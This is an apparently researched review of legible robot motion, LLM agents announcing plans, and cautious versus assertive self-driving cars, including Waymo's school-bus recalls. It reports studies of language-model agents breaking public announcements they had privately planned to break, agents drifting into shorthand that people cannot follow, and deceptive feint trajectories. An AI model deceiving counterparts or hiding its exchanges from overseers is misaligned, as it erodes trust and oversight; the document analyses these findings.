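A detour doesn't always help. If the target has a cup on either side, moving away from one means moving towards the other, so the most legible path is the straight one. The most legible path can also pass much closer to an obstacle than people would expect. This happened in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, because passing on that side indicated the goal more clearly.

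### How much exaggeration is too much

With two goals, moving further away from the wrong one always raises the legibility score. Suppose the hand swings so wide that the remaining costs are 12 to the true goal and 16 to the other. The formula gives the true goal a probability of 98%, even though the hand is now further from both cups than when it started. A person would more likely think the robot had broken down or was doing something else. The formula misses this because it divides all the probability between the two listed goals and leaves none for other explanations.

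Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a robot may depart from the expected path. The robot looks for the most legible path that satisfies

*C*[ξ] ≤ β,

where β is the highest cost the designer will accept. They call the set of allowed paths a trust region, because it is the region in which they trust their model of the observer. In the example with the cups, a β of 11 would allow the exaggerated reach that costs 10.5 but exclude the wild swing, which has a cost of 12 still to come.

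The limit keeps the robot away from situations the model gets wrong, but it doesn't correct the model. A more direct fix might be to add "something else" to the list of goals and let its probability rise as the path becomes inefficient for every other goal. But the designer would then have to decide how readily people give up on the obvious goals, which seems about as hard as choosing β.

### Tests with people

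In Dragan and Srinivasa's first study, 432 online participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person moving towards one of two nearby objects. Some participants knew the target, drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. The predictable path was rated 0.8 points higher on average than the legible one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. Correct guesses scored more the earlier they came, and wrong guesses scored nothing. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both differences support the theory, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

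HERB was an exception, because its legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as the path designed to be predictable. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's big hand would knock over the other object unless it came in from the side. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The cost function is supposed to describe what observers expect, but each of these people seemed to have a different cost function.

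A second study tested the trust region with a moving dot, using seven values of β and 297 usable participants. People guessed the dot's goal best at β = 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that performance would then fall, but it stayed roughly level up to β = 320. They noticed that with very exaggerated paths most people guessed either almost immediately or at the end, so they showed another 90 people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the β = 40 path were more confident and more often right than those who saw the direct path or the β = 320 path. People who saw the β = 320 path were also more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. Too much exaggeration therefore probably does confuse people, but the evidence comes mainly from a follow-up that the researchers designed after the main study failed to show this effect.

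*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 18 participants each prepared tea orders with a real robot, HERB. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups and the participant collected the ingredients that went with that colour, so it helped to work out early which cup the robot was reaching for. Each participant worked with functional, predictable and legible motion. Functional motion reached the cup and avoided collisions, with no regard for how it looked.

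When two cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. They took much longer with functional motion than with either. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion. Legible motion also didn't significantly shorten the whole task, partly because some people who had guessed correctly hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion.

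Two features of the experiment make legible motion look better than it might elsewhere. For the functional condition, the researchers generated a few paths and used the least legible one, so typical functional motion may be easier to read than the results suggest. They also made every reach take the same time, so the robot moved faster along the longer, legible path. A robot already moving at its top speed could not do this.

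The participants' accounts were less reliable than their timings. They rated legible motion as slightly more predictable than predictable motion. But in an online follow-up, 16 people who didn't have to guess the target chose the predictable path as the better match for what they had expected about 70% of the time. People who find a movement helpful seem to come to believe they expected it. Participants also read intentions into the functional motion, and one said the robot had "tricked me", although an algorithm had produced that motion by random search.

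### Cluttered tables and better measures

Most of these experiments used two to four objects on a tidy table. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach for one of five objects in a row, or one of 20 objects crowded together. The robot paused part of the way through each reach, and participants ranked the objects they thought it was heading for. Their guesses were much further from the target on the crowded table. (The number of objects and the crowding changed together, so the study can't say which did more harm.)

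Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues also compared their own method of planning the motion with the one that had done best in earlier comparisons. Their method treats the target as if it attracted the hand and all other objects as if they repelled it. The two did about equally well on the tidy table, but the new method did significantly better on the crowded one. A method's performance on a tidy table is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in a kitchen. Many participants still found the new method's sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother motion.

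The formulas are only moderately good at predicting what people find clear. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) applied ten ways of scoring legibility, drawn from six papers, to the same set of hand-designed movements. In the first test, 640 people watched parts of eight movements and guessed the target. Most correlations between the scores and people's success had a magnitude of around 0.5, and some had the wrong sign because the score also rewarded short paths.

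In the second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle affected how well they guessed, but most of the scores don't take it into account. Dragan and Srinivasa's score rated a straight path as clearer than the movement people found clearer. Two movements are weak evidence against the formula, but the result is a reason to check it in the place where a robot will work. Wallkotter and colleagues recommend a simpler score that depends mainly on whether the hand is heading towards the target. The most accurate method relied on people's guesses during training, and collecting them takes about as much work as running the experiment.

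Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, keep the time-weighted legibility score but stop assuming that the observer and the robot share a cost function. Their measure of predictability is

*M* = (1/*N*) log *p*(ξ | *g*, *s*),

where ξ is the robot's completed path divided into *N* steps, *g* is its goal, *s* is the situation, and *p* is the probability that people would expect this path. The designer estimates *p* from demonstrations of how people would want the robot to move, and then lowers it for motions that make people step in and correct the robot. If most people expect HERB to reach around from the side, the sideways path counts as predictable. This answers the problem that the five interviews exposed, although the estimate will only be as good as the sample. A robot tuned to factory workers might still surprise a hospital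 patient.

Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to make themselves understood mainly through motion, with lights, sounds or speech to clear up what remains. Sometimes motion isn't enough. A delivery robot that slows down in a corridor might be giving way, planning a new route or failing, and all three look alike for the first second or two. In such cases, they recommend that the robot yield explicitly or ask for clarification. They also want its behaviour to become more predictable as it becomes less certain about the people around it, and its fallback behaviour to be simple enough to recognise. This advice is sensible, but their article is a proposal and includes no test of it. Yielding also has to be readable. A robot that stops in the middle of the corridor has given way as its planner defines it, but the person opposite may still not know which side to pass on.

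### When the observer is a machine

A movement that is clear to a person may mislead another machine. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), some earlier methods give the planner and the observer the same model of the task. Real observers may have different lists of goals. Suppose that a second robot at the workbench predicts others' movements from a large collection of efficient paths. Its list of possible goals includes a bin on the far right, which also costs 10 to reach from the start. The person at the bench has ruled out the bin because nobody throws anything away at this stage of the job. Let the remaining cost to the bin be 7 on the direct path and 5.5 on the exaggerated one:

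| | Person, direct | Person, exaggerated | Second robot, direct | Second robot, exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True goal | 62% | 82% | 51% | 31% |
| Other cup | 38% | 18% | 31% | 7% |
| Bin | – | – | 19% | 62% |

The exaggerated swing that helped the person has led the machine to predict, wrongly, that the hand is heading for the bin. Similarly, when a taxi drifts towards the kerb early to show a person that it will turn right, another car's software might predict that it is pulling over. No experiment seems to have tested the same exaggerated movements on both people and trained planners, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

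Machines can also learn to be readable to each other. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a leader that knows which exit to use and a follower that has to work it out by watching. If the leader takes the shortest route, two exits look equally likely for the first five steps, so the follower makes a detour and the pair need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut, and the total falls to 16. To learn this behaviour, each agent estimates what the others believe about its goal, and its reward falls as those beliefs get further from the truth. In simulated tasks, this worked better than several standard training methods and took less training time. However, all the agents were on the same team, so none of them had a reason to hide its goal or to suspect a trick.

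Machines can often share their intentions most simply by sending their plans as data. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), each agent simulates its next few moves, compresses them into a short message and sends it to its teammates, so they don't have to infer its plan from its actions. The agent doesn't need to take a longer route to make its plan clear, and the message can cover moves that haven't begun. But this works only if both sides use the same format, and a pedestrian can't receive the message. A taxi that isn't sure who is watching should probably send its plan to any vehicle that can read it, and also start its turn a little early and a little wide to show everyone else where it is going.

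Language-model agents seem to read such messages. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), pairs of agents could save notes in a store that the instructions described as for their own convenience. Nobody told them that another agent existed. After a list showed an agent an entry by its partner, the agent went on to read one of its partner's entries in 213 of 215 cases. This shows that agents read the notes, but not whether they act on them.

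*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites research indicating that supervisors may give better corrections when a robot moves legibly. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that a robot helping with the user's own goal should make clear what it infers the user wants and how certain it is.

### Software agents that state their plans

Someone selling a bicycle to a software agent infers the agent's goal from its questions and offers, just as people infer a goal from the movement of a hand. The agent can make this easier by stating its plan, following consistent rules and giving notice early.

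A stated plan is useful only if the agent carries it out. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) had language models from four families write down a plan before bidding in auctions. Between 80% and 93% of the plans in the main set included a dollar amount, and the bids matched those amounts almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 and average gaps of 28 to 82 cents. Bad bids usually resulted from bad plans, and the largest errors came when the models planned without considering what the item was worth to them. An observer who can read such a plan can therefore predict a bad bid about as well as a good one.

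*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether three leading models were honest with their rivals about their intentions in six repeated games. In each of ten rounds, every model privately recorded what it intended to do, made a public announcement, and then acted. When a model broke its word, it had usually planned to do so. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the private plan. No model was consistently honest or dishonest, and the same one could always keep its word in one game and break it almost every time in another.

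Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding while others did not. The two groups had different payoffs from the first round, and the gap lasted through all ten. A buyer's agent may write "I will confirm by six" as a promise, while the seller's agent reads it as a forecast. The two could avoid this by agreeing on what the words mean, for example that "will confirm" obliges the buyer to pay a $10 fee if it doesn't confirm.

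When an agent is consistent, a counterpart can check its statements against its record. If an agent has said "by six" in twenty earlier sales and confirmed by six every time, the seller can rely on the phrase without knowing the agent's private plans. Consistency may also have helped GPT-5.2 win cooperation in Anwar and Georgalos's games. But the results of Shi and colleagues suggest that a good record in one kind of deal is weak evidence about another, so the seller should be cautious about relying on it when the agent moves from buying $300 bicycles to buying a $20,000 car.

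An agent also has to decide what to say first. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an algorithm that ranks the steps of a plan by how informative each would be to an observer. On average, the most informative steps were those that directly brought about the goal, followed by those that best distinguished the plan from alternatives. A bicycle buyer's agent should therefore open with "I want to collect the bicycle on Friday and pay $280 in cash" and not mention that it will first look at the photographs. If it needs its user's approval, it should say so before making the offer, so that the seller can decide whether to wait.

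Many plans never reach the people or agents who need them. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared what two models, Gemini and Gemma, wrote in their private reasoning and in messages to teammates. Both planned in most of their reasoning. Gemini planned more often than Gemma in both places, by 17 percentage points in reasoning and 35 points in messages. A developer who checks only whether an agent can plan would miss most of the difference in messages.

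Plans can change as agents pass them on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the meaning of messages can drift over several rounds even when no single message contains an obvious mistake. For example, "Friday if possible" might become "Friday" and then "Friday at the latest". *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) proposes a shared register where industrial agents enter their intentions, check them against each other's and remove them when they no longer apply. Such a register gives everyone the same wording and makes it routine to announce intentions early. It would also help with the buyer who changes their mind, provided somebody removes the old entry.

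Agents that often deal with each other may drift towards shorthand because it saves time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the compressed signals and private conventions that make machines efficient also make their exchanges harder for people to follow. For example, a shop's agent and a hire firm's agent might settle a weekly order in six characters. Their owners would then need a plain-language record and a way to check that it matches what the agents agreed.

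### Readable to whom?

Most research on legible decisions involves one agent and one human observer, as *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) points out. In a warehouse or a market, there are usually several observers, and some may want to use what they learn against the agent. For example, a thief who can tell early where a delivery robot is going can wait for it there.

The mathematics of legibility works just as well for hiding a goal. Dragan's 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extended it to deception. One way is to maximise the probability of a decoy goal, so that the robot's hand makes an exaggerated movement towards the wrong cup and turns late towards the right one.

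Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, combined both aims. Each observer sees only part of the area and has a motive between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). Their program looks for a path that is legible to friends and illegible to adversaries, either by feinting towards a decoy or by staying out of an adversary's sight. They scored each path only on the part that an observer could see:

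| Scene | Path | Legibility to friend | Legibility to adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Views partly overlap | Feint | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| Views partly overlap | Avoid adversary's view | 0.540 | 0 |
| Adversary sees everything the friend sees | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| Adversary sees everything the friend sees | Feint | 0.390 | 0.400 |

When the robot could show itself to the friend alone, it made its intention clearer to the friend without revealing anything to the adversary. When the adversary could see everything the friend saw, the feint misled both about equally. Even with a single friendly observer, the standard legible path did worse than a straight one (0.333 against 0.440) because its detour took the robot out of the observer's sight.

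In these simulations, every observer reasons exactly as Dragan and Srinivasa's formula predicts. The robot also knows in advance where each observer is looking and which side that observer is on. An agent that doesn't know what kind of counterpart it faces lacks this information. Yammanuru and colleagues add that an observer who sees the same feint repeatedly may learn to recognise it. Feints would also be a bad idea on a public road, because the pedestrian who needs to know where the taxi is going has the same view as the driver who wants to cut in front of it.

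Software can separate its audiences more easily, because only the party that holds the key can read an encrypted message. Encryption doesn't help when the friend and the adversary might be the same party, as in the bicycle market. Suppose a buyer's agent could mention that its user needs the bicycle by Saturday. A helpful seller would get it ready in time, which is worth $6 to the user. An opportunistic seller would add $20 to the price. If *h* is the chance that the seller is opportunistic, mentioning Saturday is worthwhile only if *h* is below about 23%, where 6(1 − *h*) is greater than 20*h*. The agent can often avoid this risk by revealing its next step without the reason. For example, "I can collect on Friday afternoon" gives the seller a time to work towards without showing how badly the user needs the bicycle.

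## When caution leads to freezing or exploitation

A self-driving taxi that yields whenever it is in doubt shows *conservative behaviour*, which gives up time or gain to lower the chance of harm. This is usually a sensible default for a machine among people, but it can fail in two ways. The machine may find no action that it counts as safe enough and stop making progress. People may also learn that it always yields and push in front of it every time. A pedestrian who can tell early that the taxi will stop can cross in front of it, whoever has the right of way.

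### Predictions that leave no path

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the first failure the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Stopping can also cause problems, as when driverless taxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut.

A cautious robot can freeze partly because it is uncertain where people are going. Suppose a robot meets someone walking down the middle of a corridor four metres wide. It predicts the person's position from their current speed, with a standard error that grows by 20 centimetres for every second it looks ahead. If the planner requires the robot to stay two standard errors away on either side, the robot must avoid a zone that is 0.8 metres wide one second ahead and 4 metres wide, the full width of the corridor,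 five seconds ahead. With several people in view, the zones merge and block the corridor sooner.

Several research groups tried to prevent freezing by predicting people's movements better, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that better predictions are not enough. Suppose two people walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, and the planner predicts exactly where each would walk if the robot were not there. These paths leave no gap, so the robot still stops or goes all the way round, even if the two would have been willing to move apart. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. The planner treats people's paths as fixed, when they partly depend on what the robot does.

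Trautman's solution is to predict everyone's paths together, including the robot's own. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, give the probability of a complete set of paths as

*P*(all paths) = (1/*Z*) × ψ × *P*(robot's path) × *P*(person 1's path) × … × *P*(person *n*'s path),

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The separate forecasts are still there, but the factor ψ makes any set of paths less probable if it brings two parties too close together. For each pair, at each moment, ψ includes the term

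1 − α exp(−*d* / 2*h*²),

where *d* is the distance between them, *h* sets the safety margin, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model expects them to avoid each other. With invented numbers, the meeting in the corridor might look like this:

| What happens | Weight from separate forecasts | ψ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes course | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| The robot turns back | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
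| The two people move apart and the robot passes between them | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |

The third outcome is the most probable, so the robot takes the first step along that path, observes how people respond and recalculates. It uses its forecast as its plan, which works only if the forecast is right. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind this approach is "presumably" untrue.

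They tested the method by sending a robot six metres through the lunchtime crowd in a California Institute of Technology cafeteria. Over about three months they attempted around 800 runs and collected 488. A planner that did not expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the joint model. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, that version performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A common reactive method, which chooses its next movement based on the obstacles around it, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

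So in a crowd, expecting cooperation made the robot safer as well as faster. But cooperation was easy to find in the cafeteria. The robot was slow and an operator stayed within a few metres, which probably changed how people behaved. People also had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. An early version had a camera and a laptop on a low base and was almost invisible to diners in a dense crowd, so the researchers gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

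### When people learn that a machine always yields

The joint model helps when a robot underestimates how willing people are to make room, but not when people have stopped making room because they know the robot will yield.

A one-step game of Chicken, measured in seconds of delay, shows why they might. A pedestrian and an automated car reach a crossing together. Yielding costs either of them 1 second, and a crash is as bad for each as a delay of 100 seconds. (A real crash is far worse, but small numbers make the arithmetic easier.) The pedestrian's payoff comes first:

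| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian yields** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Pedestrian goes** | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the car goes with probability *p*, the pedestrian loses 100*p* seconds on average by going and always loses 1 second by yielding. The two are equal when *p* is 1/100. The car faces the same choice, so in the equilibrium where both randomise, each goes with probability 1%, and they crash on average once in 10,000 meetings. The worse a crash would be, the smaller the chance of the other going that makes yielding as good as going. If each lost only 3 seconds in a crash, each would go with probability one third, and they would crash on average once in nine meetings.

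If the car is certain to yield, *p* is zero. Going then carries no risk for the pedestrian, and yielding would still delay her by a second, so her best response is always to go. The next pedestrian can reason the same way, and at a busy crossing the car may hardly move. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) reach the same result for a cyclist who can tell automated cars from human-driven ones. The automated car does best to stop whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist rides across every time. In front of a human driver, who might not be paying attention, the cyclist sometimes waits. As in the laboratory games where people exploited AI partners, people can exploit the machine safely because it is reliable.

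In the equilibrium where both randomise, going 1% of the time doesn't help the car. It loses 1 second on average, exactly what it loses by always yielding. The pedestrian now loses a second as well, so the threat only makes her worse off.

The car can gain only if pedestrians know its policy in advance and respond to it. Suppose everyone knows that it goes 2% of the time. A pedestrian who goes loses 2 seconds on average, so she does better to yield. If the car can see that she has stopped, it can drive on. This is a leader-follower game, and it needs more than one step because each side has to see what the other is doing.

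### Sequential Chicken

Charles Fox and colleagues proposed a version with many steps in 2018, called Sequential Chicken. The car is *y* squares from the point where the two paths cross, and the pedestrian is *x* squares from it. On each turn, both choose at the same time to move one square (SLOW) or two (FAST). The value of the game at turn *t*, *V*(*y*, *x*, *t*), is the pair of payoffs that the two can expect in equilibrium. Each choice leads to a new position with a value of its own:

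| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Car SLOW** | *V*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1, *t* + 1) | *V*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2, *t* + 1) |
| **Car FAST** | *V*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1, *t* + 1) | *V*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2, *t* + 1) |

*V*(*y*, *x*, *t*) is the equilibrium value of this table. A computer can find it by working backwards from the end of the game, when somebody has either got through or crashed. A crash means that both players are on square 0 or 1 at the same time.

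In the solution, each side's chance of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as they approach. It rises no further because of the last few squares. Suppose both are three squares away. If both choose FAST, they land on square 1 together and crash. If both choose SLOW, they land on square 2, and every possible next move ends in a crash. They avoid a crash only by choosing differently, so each chooses almost at random, and they crash about half the time. Both therefore have a strong reason to settle who goes first before then. Once one has slowed and the other hasn't, the faster one goes first.

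In the model, neither side can stop completely, even though stopping is an obvious way to escape a crash. They also can't swerve or signal except through their speed. These omissions make the model solvable, but they matter most at the distances where a crash is close.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the model with a real vehicle. Soni and Fox asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of a small automated car carrying a safety passenger. When a pedestrian and the car were on course to arrive at about the same time, the car's software solved the game and drew its next speed from the equilibrium strategy. Of the 5,773 observations, 572 were such conflict states, and pedestrians eventually won 57% of them.

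This figure does not show how often people would win on a street. After each crossing that the pedestrian won, the experimenter started the car closer to the crossing point, and after each loss he started it further away. He did this to produce more conflicts, but it also pushed the results towards an even split.

The results by distance are more informative. As people went from 4 metres to 1 metre from the crossing point, their chance of yielding rose roughly as Sequential Chicken predicts. Within the last metre, the model predicts that people yield about half the time, but nearly everyone yielded. Soni and Fox consider this discrepancy unimportant in practice because few people got that close without having yielded. It might matter more to an engineer, since an agent following the model would choose almost at random in the last metre.

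The model fitted best when a crash was treated as being as bad for pedestrians as losing 3 seconds. People would normally consider a traffic accident far worse than that, and the experiment's safety rules explain much of the result. The car's firmware limited it to 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed, and participants had to take small steps to move slowly too, so a collision would probably have been harmless. Participants also knew that the passenger would abort the crossing if they were in danger, which counted as a failed attempt. The passenger made three emergency stops, and all three pedestrians involved said that they had been testing him on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this protection.

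The 3 seconds therefore measure something like the annoyance of a failed crossing plus the discomfort of having a car come very close. The estimate is also odd because it assumes that both sides play the equilibrium for the same crash cost, although the researchers had programmed the car with a cost of 100 seconds. The experiment shows that people's behaviour resembles the model, but it had no comparison group with a car that always yielded, so it doesn't show that the model gets a car through traffic any faster.

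### Punishing bullies on a narrow bridge

A machine can also discourage people from pushing in by delaying them afterwards. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this in an online game. A participant and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents per round minus a cent for every two seconds they took to get across.

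The car in the control group obeyed the right-of-way rule but backed off the bridge if the participant drove onto it. The car in the experimental group did the same at first. But if the participant forced it back when it had the right of way, it honked, and in the next round it punished them by taking the bridge first and driving slowly enough to hold them up for 18 seconds. If they behaved well in that round, it went back to cooperating.

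Cooper and colleagues call the punishing strategy a *Stackelberg punishment*. Let π be the car's strategy and *M*(π) the driver's best response to it. The car chooses the π that makes its own expected payoff *V*(car) as high as possible, subject to a cap on what the driver can get:

maximise *V*(car | π, *M*(π)) subject to *V*(driver | π, *M*(π)) ≤ θ.

Without the cap, the car's best strategy would be to bully the driver in every round. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge for good, but the car would then lose its own reward too. Cooper and colleagues set θ at 2 cents. In the simplified game they used to calculate the strategies, a driver earned about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 cents by letting the car cross first. A driver who forced the car back therefore gained 2 cents but lost at least 8 in the next round.

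About 15% of participants never bullied the car. The other participants divided as follows:

| | Control group | Experimental group |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016). One participant in the control group explained that "the other car was completely submissive". The control group also knew they were taking advantage of the car, since only 32% called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the experimental group. Punishment made the car seem only slightly less fair, with 85% of the experimental group calling its driving fair, compared with 91% of the control group.

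More than half of the bullies in the experimental group bullied the car again at least once, although most stopped after a few punished rounds. The horn may also have helped deter them, because only the punishing car used it. Participants in early trials did not understand the car's behavior until the researchers added the honking, which suggests that people have to understand a punishment for it to work.

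Getting the same result on a road would be harder. The participant met the same car again within a minute, and nobody else was waiting. A taxi that blocked a street for 18 seconds to teach one driver a lesson would also delay everyone else in the queue, and the driver might not meet that taxi again for months. The method suits places where the same people and machines meet every day, such as a warehouse or a hospital corridor.

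### Waymo becomes more assertive

Some drivers seem to treat robotaxis the way the control group treated the virtual car. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes first at junctions even when it isn't her turn, because she knows that a Waymo will stop. According to WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Katherine Bindley told an interviewer that Waymos used to let the other driver go whenever two cars reached a four-way stop together. These anecdotes are consistent with the smaller gaps that drivers left when cutting in front of Waymo's cars, though relative speed may explain some of that difference.

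By late 2025 Waymo had changed how its cars drive. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Waymo product manager Chris Ludwick said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because the city is so busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One regular passenger recalled being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. The newer software will cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery lorry, as a human driver would.

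Other people were less happy with the new style. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. Witnesses described a lane change without a signal and a rolling stop, although Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, pulled over an empty Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not fine it because California law at the time did not let them cite a car without a driver.

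There isn't enough evidence to blame the assertive style for such violations. Waymo denies programming its cars to break rules, and the cars also had trouble with traffic rules before the change. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how they responded to traffic controls, after reports that included cars driving in lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

### The school-bus investigations

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped beside a school bus in this state, then drove round the front of it and along its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident, which the agency began investigating on 17 October. According to Claims Journal (2025), Waymo told reporters that its car had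 approached from an angle where the lights and the stop sign were not visible.

Waymo gave a more general explanation when it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. Its cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses, according to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what others would do, and a car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated every affected car so that waiting for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way.

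The filing does not mention the assertive style. The software release and the press reports of bolder driving date from the same few months, but that is weak evidence of a connection. Still, the fault is closely related to freezing, in which a robot wrongly predicts that nobody will make room for it. These cars wrongly predicted that a parked bus needed them to make room, and a rule meant to stop them from holding up traffic then made them move when they should have waited.

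Some later incidents had another cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its system then prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, counted six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars. Its investigation was still open when it published this preliminary report in March.

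In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo reports no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not yet made a finding or established what caused the later incidents.

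### What the crash figures cover

Waymo's cars have a good safety record overall. IIHS compared their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, counting only crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. Per mile, the driverless cars had 68% fewer. The difference varied a lot between cities:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
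| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (small sample) |

The figures cover crashes from 2021 to 2024, before the change in style that Bindley reported. They are good evidence that cars that yielded a great deal could also be safe, but they can't show whether the more assertive ones are equally safe. The total is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, so the estimates for single cities are less precise. The count also includes only crashes that involved a Waymo, so it might miss one in which a driver behind a hesitating taxi swerved round it and hit someone else.

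San Francisco had a much smaller advantage than Phoenix or Los Angeles, and it is also the city where Ludwick considered assertiveness most necessary. Dense traffic could explain both. A comparison of one city before and after the change would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Should a machine make threats?

In Sequential Chicken, the car's threat works because there is some chance that it will not yield. Soni and Fox argue that this chance can be very small. If pedestrians would accept a million seconds of delay (about 12 days) to avoid a crash, the one-step game requires the car to go without yielding only once in a million meetings. Human drivers unintentionally pose a larger risk than that because they are sometimes inattentive, which is one reason pedestrians wait for them.

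But the argument depends on everyone understanding the threat. Suppose that on each of Waymo's roughly 1.5 million monthly rides in California, the car meets ten pedestrians, and that 1% of them step out regardless because they are children, cannot see well or are looking at a phone. If the cars deliberately hit one in a million of the people who stepped out, they would hit about two people a year, or 180 if nobody heeded the threat. Those hit would disproportionately be people the threat could not have deterred.

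There is also a moral difference between failing to stop and planning not to. A company that could have stopped its car but programmed it to choose at random whether to stop would have a hard time justifying this to a victim's family, even if the policy saved many other people a few seconds each. The company could bluff instead, by making the car look as if it might not stop but always having it brake in the end. Three participants tested Soni and Fox's safety passenger, which suggests that people would soon discover such a bluff.

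Soni and Fox prefer to replace the risk of a crash with a smaller, more frequent penalty, such as the car coming uncomfortably close. This avoids planned injuries, but if a close approach causes a pedestrian only 3 seconds' worth of discomfort, the car has to be ready to do it in a third of all meetings. A street full of cars that regularly crowd people would be unpleasant to walk on, especially for anyone who is frail or easily startled. Coming close also leaves less room for error in the car's predictions.

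A milder version seems easier to defend. The taxi could start moving promptly when it has the right of way, so that others can see it isn't giving up its turn, and still brake for anyone who goes anyway. People usually respond to such movements, and car makers can plan for this. At least part of what Waymo calls assertiveness appears to be this milder kind, since Bindley describes cars that now tend to go when they reach a four-way stop first.

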